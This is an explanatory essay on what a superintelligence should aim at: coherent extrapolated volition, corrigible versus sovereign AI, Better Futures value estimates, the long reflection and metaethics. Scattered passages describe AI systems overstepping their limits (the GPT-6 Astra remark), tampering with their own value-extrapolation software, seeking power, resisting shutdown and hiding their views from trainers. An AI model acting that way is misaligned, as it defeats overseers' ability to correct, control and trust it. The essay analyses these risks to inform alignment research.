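Arbital's answer is that everyone now alive should count equally, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. The dead and other mammals don't count directly. If people ought to care about animals, people's extrapolated wishes should reflect that, whereas animals' own extrapolated wishes might be very strange. The living are also an obvious group to settle on because they are the people who could object to the project.

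A commenter on the entry didn't find it obvious, since somebody rich might propose weighting people by their present influence, and somebody old-fashioned might want to include every human who has ever lived. The commenter argued that equal weights are an odd choice if the purpose is to avoid a fight over AI, because they take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

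Bensinger has defended equal weights as a starting point because they are simple and less likely than the alternatives to cause controversy. The people whose wishes the AI extrapolates could then choose something more sophisticated. He also predicted that extrapolating his wishes alone would lead to the same outcome, because he would want to take everyone else into account and a tiny share of the universe would satisfy his selfish desires.

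This is reassuring only if most people are like Bensinger in that respect. Arbital's entry proposes a check for the case where, say, 90% of humanity would happily keep artificial people as slaves even after ideal reflection. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes, then extrapolates the wishes of the project's contributors alone and lets them accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again without the parts of people that would ignore others if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. The check might prevent an atrocity, but it also gives the contributors a veto over humanity's extrapolated wishes, and weighting everyone equally was supposed to avoid that kind of privilege.

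Looking at the result before acting on it raises a similar difficulty. Greeks who looked might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and override the answer. But if they refused on principle to look, a programming error might lead the system to turn them into paperclips. One suggestion is to let a single volunteer look and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody else learns what the volunteer saw.

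### Doing what is right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered two alternatives that rely less on what people want. The first is to tell an AI to do what is morally right, and let it use its greater intelligence to find out what that is. If moral facts exist, the AI wouldn't go along with slavery however many people wanted it. But morality might demand more than people are willing to give. If the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure, the AI might replace humanity with whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people would accept it if the right thing were to fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard and let humanity gradually die out.

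Bostrom's second, milder alternative is for the AI to take whichever morally permissible action humanity's CEV would prefer. This would still rule out slavery, and it would let people keep a future of their own unless that were morally impermissible.

Both alternatives use moral words that somebody has to turn into a question a machine can answer. Arbital argues that people who say they have no idea what "right" means must know something about it, since they're sure that counting paperclips isn't the answer, and that this knowledge has to go into the AI somehow. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defines asking what is right as asking what our present way of making decisions would conclude if we knew more, considered more arguments and understood ourselves better. Under this definition, "do what is right" is nearly the same instruction as "do what we would want". Someone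 who believes in moral facts that hold regardless of what anybody would want will reject the definition, but if there are no such facts, Bostrom's AI would have nothing to find.

Christiano tried to state a goal of this kind in mathematics. In the proposal he outlined in 2012, a hypothetical person deliberates for a very long time, and the outcome of that process defines the AI's goal. He used a similar definition later. As Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, put it in symbols, the AI would maximise the expected value of

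U(w) = how good he would judge the world *w* to be after idealised reflection

Christiano (2012) thought his proposal in *A formalization of indirect normativity* was the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursues it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution.

An AI probably couldn't carry out so much deliberation exactly, so somebody would have to say what counts as a good approximation. Critics also worried that if the hypothetical person tried to predict what the AI would do, the AI might be able to influence the verdict through its own choices, and so obtain a goal that was easy to achieve. Christiano's definition is much more precise than "do what is right", but the process it defines could still give a bad answer.

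### Which idealised self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds idealisation attractive but argues that no neutral standard determines which idealised self a person should listen to. If a robot had "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its head, engineers could make it cleverer and check that the instruction stayed the same. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions. Idealisation is supposed to tell them what their values are, so they cannot require it to leave those values unchanged.

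Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with complete information, which would probably need a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that bounce between microscopic mirrors. It says that the patterns probably aren't conscious, that it can't explain their appeal to him, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created it, but brainwashed people also agree with the views they were given. He asks whether "knowing more" should include reading a novel that turns altruists into egoists without stating anything false. The order in which somebody reads books or meets people might also change the values they end up with.

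People could look for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, such as full information. But full information wouldn't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. They could use whatever procedure they already favour, but they may be torn between several, or favour one that locks in their mistakes. Fred's wish to be free of hatred is also just another desire, and it isn't clear why it should overrule the hatred. They could instead use the procedure they would favour if idealised, but then they would first need to know how to idealise themselves. A person brainwashed into loving paperclips could sincerely say they had discovered what really matters.

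CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" doesn't avoid this, because it relies on either our present wishes or our extrapolated ones. Nobody knows whether different procedures would converge on similar answers anyway.

Bensinger's general defence of CEV is that it was meant as an informal description of what people would do anyway if they wanted to work out their values, not as a complete specification of morality. He thinks anyone who finds it obvious has probably understood it. This is a good answer for people reflecting for themselves, since they can change their methods as they go, but a machine has to run a particular procedure. If Carlsmith is right, the designers' choice between several reasonable procedures could decide what happens to whole galaxies.

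Yudkowsky's cheesecake rule would limit the damage. Under it, the galaxy-sized Carlsmith might be able to stop people from destroying something precious, but he couldn't make them build the mirrors. However, this is one of the rules Yudkowsky decided might not belong in the first step.

### The system must still aim at the procedure

Even if philosophers agreed on exactly how to extrapolate people's wishes, engineers would still have to build an AI that did this and acted on the result. Calling a program "volition-extrapolating" doesn't ensure that it works out what people would want. Yudkowsky imagines a program with that label that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving of the plant's leaves.

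The AI would need a concept of a person that still applied when its model of the world changed, just as the diamond-maker needed such a concept of diamond. It would have to distinguish teaching Fred something from manipulating him. It would also have to care about what people would really want. If it cared instead about the number its own extrapolation software produced, it would have a reason to tamper with that software.

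According to Arbital, even phrases like "know more" seem to depend on human values. Engineers might therefore need an AI that understood what people meant before they could tell it to carry out CEV, and they would probably have to teach it to understand this, since the understanding is too complicated to program. CEV would then be built on a system that does what people mean, which would itself be built on a system that learns goals. An AI carrying out CEV would also be autonomous and have an open-ended mission, and AIs of this kind have the strongest reasons to gain power.

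So a procedure solves only part of the "hard" problem. It could keep the programmers' moral mistakes from becoming permanent, and nobody would have to list 245 drives, but aiming the system would still be about as technically difficult as before.

### A sovereign or a system that accepts correction

People could instead build a corrigible AI, which doesn't know exactly what they want but lets the people responsible for it correct it, modify it and shut it down. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky contrasts this with a sovereign that follows CEV, and warns that people who blur the two can confuse themselves about how difficult alignment is.

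The safeguards of one design can't be used to defend the other. A CEV sovereign would shut down if it concluded that humanity would want this on reflection, but nobody could make it do so by asking, so worries about CEV can't be answered by saying that people could always switch the AI off. A corrigible AI has to accept the off-switch because its values may be wrong, so its defenders can't assume that it would share ours.

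Yudkowsky expects either design to fail with present methods. He thinks CEV is too complicated for people to teach on the first try, and that a sovereign with slightly wrong values wouldn't let them try again. Corrigibility seems to him less hopeless, but it conflicts with a capable AI's reasons to stay switched on. He compares teaching it to getting a system that understands addition to say that 222 + 222 = 555. Engineers might get that answer in training, but he expects the system to return to ordinary arithmetic on problems unlike any it trained on.

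Christiano is more hopeful about corrigibility. He argues that an AI which tries to do what its operator currently wants would usually accept correction, because operators want to stay informed and in control. It could be wrong about many of an operator's tastes and still realise that the operator wouldn't want it to lie or disable the off-switch. He also thinks that a roughly corrigible AI would tend to become more so, since it would help people find and repair its remaining faults. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning that engineers only have to get close enough for the system to move the rest of the way, which is much more room for error than CEV allows.

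Yudkowsky treats accepting correction as an exception to the AI's reasoning, whereas Christiano thinks it follows from the AI's goal. Christiano's argument therefore works only if training produces an AI whose actual goal is to help its operator. Giving an AI that goal is itself a problem of aiming, though the target is simpler than CEV. GPT-6 Astra sometimes knowingly overstepped its limits, so it evidently wasn't reliably inside Christiano's basin, though this doesn't show that no basin exists.

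Even a perfectly corrigible AI would leave people to decide what the future should look like, and their present wishes may be a poor guide. One critic compared serving people's short-term preferences to giving an ape the controls of nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in 2004 with the example of a genie that explains to Fred why his wish would be fatal, then grants it because Fred angrily insists. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. He now thinks people should attempt coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) only after a more limited AI has removed the immediate danger.

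### If ants gave the orders

Conitzer raises a problem that would remain even if a superintelligence sincerely wanted to follow our instructions. The superintelligence would have options that people can't imagine, and our concepts might not fit them. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with their own wishes, and writes short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

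In one memoir, the humans enjoy killing anteaters. They set up enormous anteater farms and release the anteaters beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this and wouldn't understand it if the humans explained. In another, the humans may only take actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, they steer infected ants away from the colony, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Humans who may only answer questions do no better, because they can't explain infectious disease to an ant.

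These examples weaken the case for corrigibility, since people can only correct what they notice and understand. Conitzer also includes a memoir about a procedure that resembles CEV, in which a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following a human idea of what is good for ants.

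He suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well may require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't conclude that the attempt is hopeless. Computer scientists often find useful methods for problems they don't expect to solve efficiently in general, and people might find reasonably good answers to philosophical problems with help from weaker AI or a long period of reflection.

The comparison with ants may be too pessimistic. People have language, and with enough time and help they might be able to understand everything that matters. Conitzer isn't confident of this, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century of work. He also assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, while Soares expects people to build and become stranger kinds of minds.

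People can also have wishes about things they have never heard of. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. An AI could use wishes like that to avoid many disasters, but not to work out whether Fred would want the mirrors.

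## How much depends on the answer, and whether humans could find it unaided

If a superintelligence might struggle to work out what people would want, perhaps people should work it out for themselves. Soares thinks they would do much worse without its help. His reason for caring about the "hard" problem amounts to this argument:

1. The futures that humanity might survive to see differ enormously in value.
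2. Humans without superintelligent help would find the best of them slowly or never.
3. More intelligence helps people answer questions about value.
4. The help has to be reliable, because people couldn't check all of it.
5. So solving the "hard" alignment problem matters for the long-run future.

If the first premise is false, almost any future in which humanity survives will be good enough, and people can concentrate on surviving. If the second is false, people could reach the best futures unaided, provided they avoided disaster. A separate problem is whether more intelligence helps with questions of value, and how people could tell.

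### Surviving and flourishing

According to the philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, there are two ways to improve the long-run future. People can make it more likely that humanity avoids extinction or a permanent loss of control, or they can improve the future that follows if it does. He calls these Surviving and Flourishing, and multiplies them:

expected value = (probability of surviving) × (value of the future if humanity survives)

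He measures value as a share of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. His illustration uses an 80% chance of survival and a future that is 10% as good as it could be, figures he says are close to his own views:

As things stand: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

With survival guaranteed: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10

With the best future guaranteed if humanity survives: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and the future, if we survive, would have 10% of the best possible value. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 percentage points to the expected value, and perfecting the future would add 72, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival. If the chance of survival is 95% and the future's value is 5%, perfecting the future adds 361 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

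The result depends heavily on the inputs. Someone as pessimistic as Soares might give humanity a 10% chance of surviving and expect the survivors to achieve half of what they could. Guaranteeing survival would then raise the expected value of the future from 5% to 50% of the maximum, while perfecting the future without changing the odds of survival would raise it only to 10%. So Soares can believe that futures differ enormously in value and still want people to solve the "easy" problem first.

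MacAskill concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. He doesn't claim that the larger gain is also easier to get, and he thinks the strongest argument against his view is that it's unclear how much anyone can do to improve the far future. His 10% is an estimate. In an earlier book he put the figure below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10%, and later settled on 5–10%.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, define "10% as good" using gambles. They give extinction a value of 0, and give a value of 1 to a future that goes as well as the luckiest one in 10,000. A future is worth 0.1 if it's exactly as good as a 10% chance of that best future and a 90% chance of extinction. So anyone who values a happy and peaceful world at 0.1 is saying that an 11% chance of that best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better, though they may still think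 it would be wrong to take the gamble. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this doesn't seem intuitively obvious, and they argue for it in a long essay.

### Why a wonderful future might fall far short

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and even animals suffer very little. They think this world might still have missed most of the value that was possible, for reasons its inhabitants might never notice.

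Much depends on the answer partly because the future could be very large. A civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If a future with more happy lives is better, a civilisation that stays in one solar system therefore loses almost all the value it could have created, although nobody living there would feel the loss.

Its inhabitants might also treat digital minds badly, for instance by owning them as we own software. But giving those minds full rights might be a mistake too. They could multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values are especially valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that often no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, and they don't take a side on this one.

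Even happiness is disputed as a goal. Some philosophers think that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, while others include things like friendship and knowledge. The disagreement rarely matters today, because better health and more money usually help on either view. But a civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between them. If it filled the galaxy with machines that feel nothing but bliss, it would have wasted nearly all of the galaxy on the second view.

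Past generations made moral mistakes on this scale without noticing. Many societies practised slavery, and often it wasn't obvious even to the victims that it was wrong. It would be surprising if ours were the first generation to make no such mistakes.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a simple model of how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. In it, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. So a future in the top quarter may have only 7% of the value of an exceptional one.

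Much of this comes from multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, a future that beat three quarters of the others would score about 0.59 and a one-in-a-thousand future about 0.87, so the good future would have about two thirds of the value of the exceptional one. Multiplication seems right for some combinations, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony. It seems wrong for others, since a happy world with dull art is a bit worse than one with great art but hasn't lost most of its value.

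### Might many futures be about equally good?

Many people would say that once everybody has a long, happy and free life, further improvements hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse call moral views like this "easygoing", and call a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. They argue that it's surprisingly difficult to construct a plausible easygoing view.

The natural way to build one is to put a ceiling on value, so that each extra galaxy of happy people adds less than the one before. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe is enormous and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Within that small range, each extra galaxy adds almost as much value as the one before, so twice as many happy galaxies would still be about twice as good.

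The ceiling could instead apply only to what humanity contributes, in which case it matters how good and bad things combine. Suppose that the value of good things and the harm of bad things level off separately, and that one happy solar system is enough to reach half the maximum value. If harm levels off in the same way, one miserable solar system reaches half the maximum harm. A civilisation that spread to all 10²² stars within reach could then get nearly the maximum value from its good parts, and lose half of it because of misery around a single star. On this view, a great future could be small, but it would have to be almost completely free of suffering.

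Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling gives an easygoing view. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that this makes tiny changes matter too much. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough happy galaxies to make the whole no better than extinction, adding one happy solar system would bring the total more than halfway to the best possible future.

This is a good objection to that formula, but it may not trouble someone who never relied on one. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider only views that can rank every pair of futures and that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They acknowledge that the ranking requirement is a substantial assumption. Someone might think a small, peaceful civilisation and one that fills the galaxies are both excellent and neither is better, and so wouldn't accept that the small one has lost nearly everything.

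People could also be unsure which view is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three equally likely moral theories. Two have a ceiling and value common-sense utopia at 0.8, while the third has none and values it at 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia beats any gamble with less than a 53% chance of the best future and extinction otherwise. But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more reasonable to assume that the gap matters far more on the theory without a ceiling, in which case that theory dominates and the average becomes fussy too. They draw no strong conclusion, because philosophers have no agreed way to compare stakes across theories.

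In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader accepted that the target is narrow but questioned whether anyone should aim for it. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humanity to miss the best futures, the reader suggested looking for a very good and stable situation that is easier to reach. Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would mostly recommend the same things, such as preventing a few people from taking all the power. The reader replied that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome.

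Moorhouse also warned against taking the fractions as a measure of how bleak a future would be. A world with a hundred-thousandth of the possible value could still be far better than ours, and the joy in it would be real. The argument's first premise is strong for people who think that twice as many good lives are about twice as good, but for those who think value levels off, its strength depends on unsettled technical questions.

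### Soares's odds for humans on their own

People can often hit a narrow target if they aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers have built many aeroplanes. The second premise is about how well humans would aim without help.

Soares estimated this when Bensinger asked him to sort possible futures into seven bins. He imagined that humans never build advanced AI or radically increase their own intelligence, and that no aliens turn up. He considers this close to impossible, and supposes that somebody running our universe as a simulation keeps stopping us. I divided each of his odds by their total, 73, to get the percentages below.

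| Bin | Meaning | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
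| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0 | under 0.5% |

Soares calls these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, so the exact figures don't matter much. But he puts about 82% of the probability in the two best bins, which is surprisingly optimistic for someone who thinks giving up superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

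He says he isn't cynical about people. If those who dislike how their society works can always leave and try something else, he expects humans eventually to spread to the stars and make good use of them. An enormous number of people, working together very slowly, could do a decent amount of what a superintelligence would have done. He is much less hopeful if nobody can leave, because a bad system might last forever.

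His case therefore rests on how much better a Strong Utopia is than a Weak one. Weak Utopia covers everything from just under 95% of the possible value down to those merely human civilisations, and he gives no average for it. Call the average *w*. Counting a Strong Utopia as 1 and every bin below Weak Utopia as 0:

expected value ≈ 0.14 + 0.68 × w

If *w* is 0.9, unaided humans can expect about 75% of the best possible future, and superintelligence could add at most 25 percentage points, compared with about 15% and up to 85 points if *w* is 0.01. Someone with an easygoing view of value would choose a *w* near 0.9. On a fussy view, *w* could easily be 0.01 or less, because some other arrangement might make far better use of the resources that human minds would be using.

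Soares's default guess is that a future without superintelligence would be worse by orders of magnitude. His odds don't quite support this as a claim about expected value. A 14% chance of getting at least 95% of the possible value is alone worth about 13% of the best future, so expected value falls by at most a factor of about eight, unless the dystopias are extremely bad. A typical future without superintelligence could still be thousands of times worse than the best one.

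### Competition from aliens

The guess fits better with a second set of odds, which allows for aliens. Soares thinks that if humans never had superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that an alien species overpowers them, a 30% chance that an alien-built AI does, and only a 20% chance that humans keep control. Bensinger rounded the resulting odds for the seven bins to 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 : about 0. The two best bins now have only 18% of the probability, and Strong Utopia has 3%. So by Soares's figures, aliens harm humanity's prospects far more than any human failure to work out what is good.

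Soares has a separate argument for expecting aliens. If intelligent life is rare, humanity could have appeared at any time when the chemistry was right. If it is common, species that want more resources will eventually claim everything, so new species can appear only early in the universe's history. Humanity seems to have appeared early, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible. He takes this as weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life is common. But since nobody has claimed Earth yet, he expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away.

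That is a lot to infer from when a single species appeared, and Soares says he doesn't know enough cosmology to be confident about the dates. Even if he's right, humans would need technology as good as the aliens', not necessarily help with questions of value. Soares expects two civilisations with the best possible technology to trade, because neither could easily destroy the other. An AI that ran humanity's defences might be enough to put humans in that position. Guarding a region of space for ever is an open-ended goal, so the AI's makers would have to solve part of the "hard" problem, but they wouldn't need a theory of what the future should look like.

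There is also plenty of time to prepare, since Soares himself puts a meeting with aliens hundreds of millions or billions of years in the future.

### A long reflection

Some philosophers think humanity should use such time to decide what it wants. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description of this process from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. People would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before making any irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. Toby Ord, who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, has suggested centuries or more, after humanity has first brought the risk of permanent catastrophe down to a very low level. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

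By Soares's estimate, light from the nearest aliens would take 100 million years to reach us, and even a million years is only 1% of that. So people would lose little if they found the best futures slowly. The argument's second premise holds only if people would get stuck before finding them.

They might get stuck because they never agree. Nearly everyone today wants better health and more wealth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is mostly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once people had plenty of both, they would have to decide what to use them for. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start in the same place and each go 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. If every step is random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so reflecting for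 a million years rather than a century would leave people 100 times further apart on average. But if good arguments draw people towards the same answer, more time should bring them closer together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about treating the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy as evidence that humans could find the answer unaided. We judge past values by our own, so history will tend to look like progress whichever way it went. Much of the improvement also came from people protesting against injustices they had suffered. Chickens can't protest, and future engineers might design digital minds that never complain. People who will never exist because a civilisation chose to stay small can't object either. A long reflection would have to deal with these cases.

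*The Long (Self-)Correction* makes a more basic objection, that people have a bigger problem than lack of time. It argues that humans aren't safe, and can't safely build or oversee powerful AI or serve as the standard for its values. If people are prone to manipulation or to fooling themselves, an extra thousand years might only give their mistakes longer to take hold. This is also a problem for Soares, because people would have to choose the procedure his superintelligence followed.

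The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, thinks the long reflection itself would be dangerous. Small changes in technology and habits add up, within decades, to changes that nobody could realistically undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger global control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks this would amount to world government. People who grew up under it would get used to a world that hardly changed, and might come to see that as ideal. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

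A long reflection that never ended would fail by its proponents' own standards, so it doesn't answer Hanson to say that he has little wish to steer the distant future by today's values. That may explain why he sees the costs of a long reflection more clearly than the benefits.

A better reply is that people could let societies develop as they liked and hold back only the few decisions that would settle everything, such as who gets to claim other star systems. But somebody would still have to stop the most impatient group from leaving first, which could take a world government or very strong cooperation between states. Defence might also be so much easier than attack that cautious groups could take their time without being conquered. That would make Hanson's worry much weaker, though cautious groups might still lose the unclaimed stars to faster ones.

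Soares also wants humanity to have as much time as it needs, so he and the supporters of a long reflection agree on much. The Institute's description even allows for people with improved mental abilities. MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without knowing in advance what they are, and considers a long reflection one possible form of it. The dispute with Soares is over whether such a society could ever reach those outcomes without a superintelligence.

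### Enhanced people and better tools

Soares's odds leave out any radical increase in human intelligence, so they are no evidence against trying one. Enhanced people would start with human values, so nobody would have to describe those values to a machine. But their values might change as they were enhanced. Carlsmith imagines becoming a galaxy-sized version of himself that wants mirrors instead of puppies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people who can enhance themselves to become less alike, because some would stay as they are while others would copy their minds into computers and alter them in many different ways. Enhanced children would also take decades to grow up, and somebody might build AGI first.

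Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to keep people roughly as they are and give them better tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that people shouldn't build systems with all three. Developers could still make very capable tools for medicine or science, and people would still decide what to use them for. He proposes enforcing this restriction partly by limiting the computing power developers may use.

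Humans with such tools would be much better off than the ones in Soares's hypothetical, who never get advanced AI. Soares himself says the outcome depends a lot on how much AI assistance people have. Good tools could correct factual errors and show where an argument fails, which would settle the moral disagreements that are about facts. They could also make Soares's second premise less likely to be true, without anyone having to aim a superintelligence at anything.

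Soares would presumably answer that people with tools can still keep fewer than ten things in mind at once, and would miss most of what a greater mind could discover. If a Weak Utopia has 90% of the value of a Strong one, avoiding the loss would hardly justify the risk of building a superintelligence. If it has 1%, people who adopted Aguirre's plan permanently would give up most of what the future could hold. They could instead adopt it temporarily and decide about superintelligence later, and they would lose little by waiting if the stars will still be available then.

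## Whether more intelligence gives better answers about value, and how anyone could tell

Tools that correct factual errors would help people decide what the future should look like, and a superintelligence could presumably correct many more. Soares, who calls intelligence our world's universal problem-solver, expects a superintelligence to do more than correct errors. He thinks more intelligence can make the difference between finding a solution quickly and never finding it. This is easier to believe about curing cancer than about questions of value. Even if a superintelligence had better answers about value, people would still need some way to tell whether they were better.

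### Facts, consequences and basic values

Suppose a future civilisation is deciding whether to fill an empty galaxy with digital minds. The decision depends partly on facts, such as whether the minds would be conscious and whether physics allows so many of them, and partly on what follows from principles the citizens already accept. It also depends on basic values, the things people care about for their own sake. Someone could know that the minds would be conscious and happy and still wonder whether a galaxy full of them is better than an empty one.

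Greater intelligence clearly helps with facts. People's intuitions about consciousness look especially unreliable, since they readily imagine that stick figures in a comic strip have rich mental lives. Soares also thinks something could be very good at getting results without being conscious. He imagines a time machine that tries a random series of actions and, if they don't fill the universe with paperclips, resets the universe and tries again. It would look like a brilliant planner, though it never thinks. A mature science of the mind might show whether a digital mind was more like a person or the time machine.

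Philosophers disagree about how much such a science could show. In one thought experiment, a scientist called Mary has learned every physical fact about colour vision without leaving a black-and-white room. Some philosophers think she learns a new fact when she first sees red, while others think she only gets a new way of representing what she already knew. If philosophers can't agree on what complete physical knowledge would tell Mary about her own experience, they may not agree that a superintelligence has settled whether a digital mind has experiences. That question could therefore be nearly as hard to check as a question of value.

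Intelligence also helps people see what their principles commit them to. For example, many people would accept that adding happy people to a world doesn't make it worse, as long as nobody else loses anything. Many would also accept that a world gets better if it becomes more equal and both total and average happiness rise. Now take 10 billion people whose lives are each worth 100:

1. Add 10 billion people whose lives are worth 1. The world is no worse, and the average is 50.5.
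2. Raise or lower everyone to 51. The world is more equal, and the total and the average are both higher, so it is better.
3. Repeat both steps, doubling the population each time and always ending half a point above the average.

After ten rounds there are about 10 trillion people with lives worth about 2 each. According to the two principles, this world is better than the first. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a result like this the Repugnant Conclusion.

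Philosophers took a long time to notice this conflict, and a superintelligence could probably find thousands of similar ones. People would then have to accept each conclusion or give up one of the principles that led to it, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which they should do. Whether more intelligence would help them choose depends on what moral claims are about and what could make them true, which are questions in metaethics.

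### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. If they are right, there are moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% or so chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even if such AIs didn't find the right answers, they would probably get closer than humans.

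He argues that people already know many things that nobody can check. For example, you know that no leprechaun appeared in your bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. Evolution selected people for having descendants, not for getting questions like that right, but their general ability to reason turned out to work on philosophy too. AI developers could aim directly at good philosophical reasoning, so they might do better than evolution did.

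Other philosophers draw nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* considers arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to cast doubt on them. For example, if parents believe they should put their own children first because ancestors who did so left more descendants, they would believe it whether or not it was true. A superintelligence that took such arguments seriously might reject many of the values its makers had tried to give it. It might be right to do so, but its makers would be judging its conclusion by the same intuitions it had told them not to trust.

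People also have to act on the truth once they have found it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether future decision-makers will come to agree on a correct moral view and be motivated by it. One worry is that the correct view may be too strange to motivate anyone. If morality turned out to require Conitzer's galaxy of lizards, most people would probably understand the argument but not act on it.

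An AI that was persuaded by moral realism might also side with morality against its users. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* argues that because metaethics is unsolved, a competent philosopher should be unsure whether serving human wishes is always right. An AI penalised in training for such doubts may adopt whatever philosophical theory makes obedience look unproblematic, or learn to hide what it thinks. The training would then have damaged the philosophical ability its makers wanted to use. A commenter suggested dividing the work between one system that does philosophy and has no plans of its own, another that advises institutions, and others that just follow instructions. This might work, but someone would still have to decide when to act on the philosophical system's conclusions.

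### If values depend on a person's own reflection

Other people think that a person ought to want whatever they would want after reflecting in the right way. On this view, answering a question about value means predicting what a person would want, and intelligence is good for making predictions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make the AI's job easier, because one can in principle verify what people would care about in different circumstances.

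That is true of short reflections. An AI could predict that a woman would give up meat after a month working in a slaughterhouse, and she could test this by working there. But nobody could test a prediction about what she would want after a million years of reflection. Carlsmith also raises the problem that a person can be idealised in many ways, and if she has no view about which should count, the AI's intelligence doesn't give her one.

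On this theory, an AI that reflected on its own values would find out what *it* should want, which might have nothing to do with what people should want. A superintelligence could be much wiser than us in that sense and still be no use as a guide. It helps only if it is trying to work out what we should want, and a theory that makes this easier for a superintelligence gives no reason to expect that it will be trying.

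### If people never agree

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that rational people would agree about ethics if they talked for long enough. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, they recommend planning for lasting disagreement. Different communities would have different norms, and institutions would keep the conflicts between them manageable.

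Thousands of years of moral disagreement don't prove that perfectly informed people would disagree, because nobody has ever been perfectly informed. But anyone who wants to stake the future on moral convergence needs a positive reason to expect it. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect it by default either. They are more hopeful about a future in which some people come to care about what is really good and make deals with everyone else.

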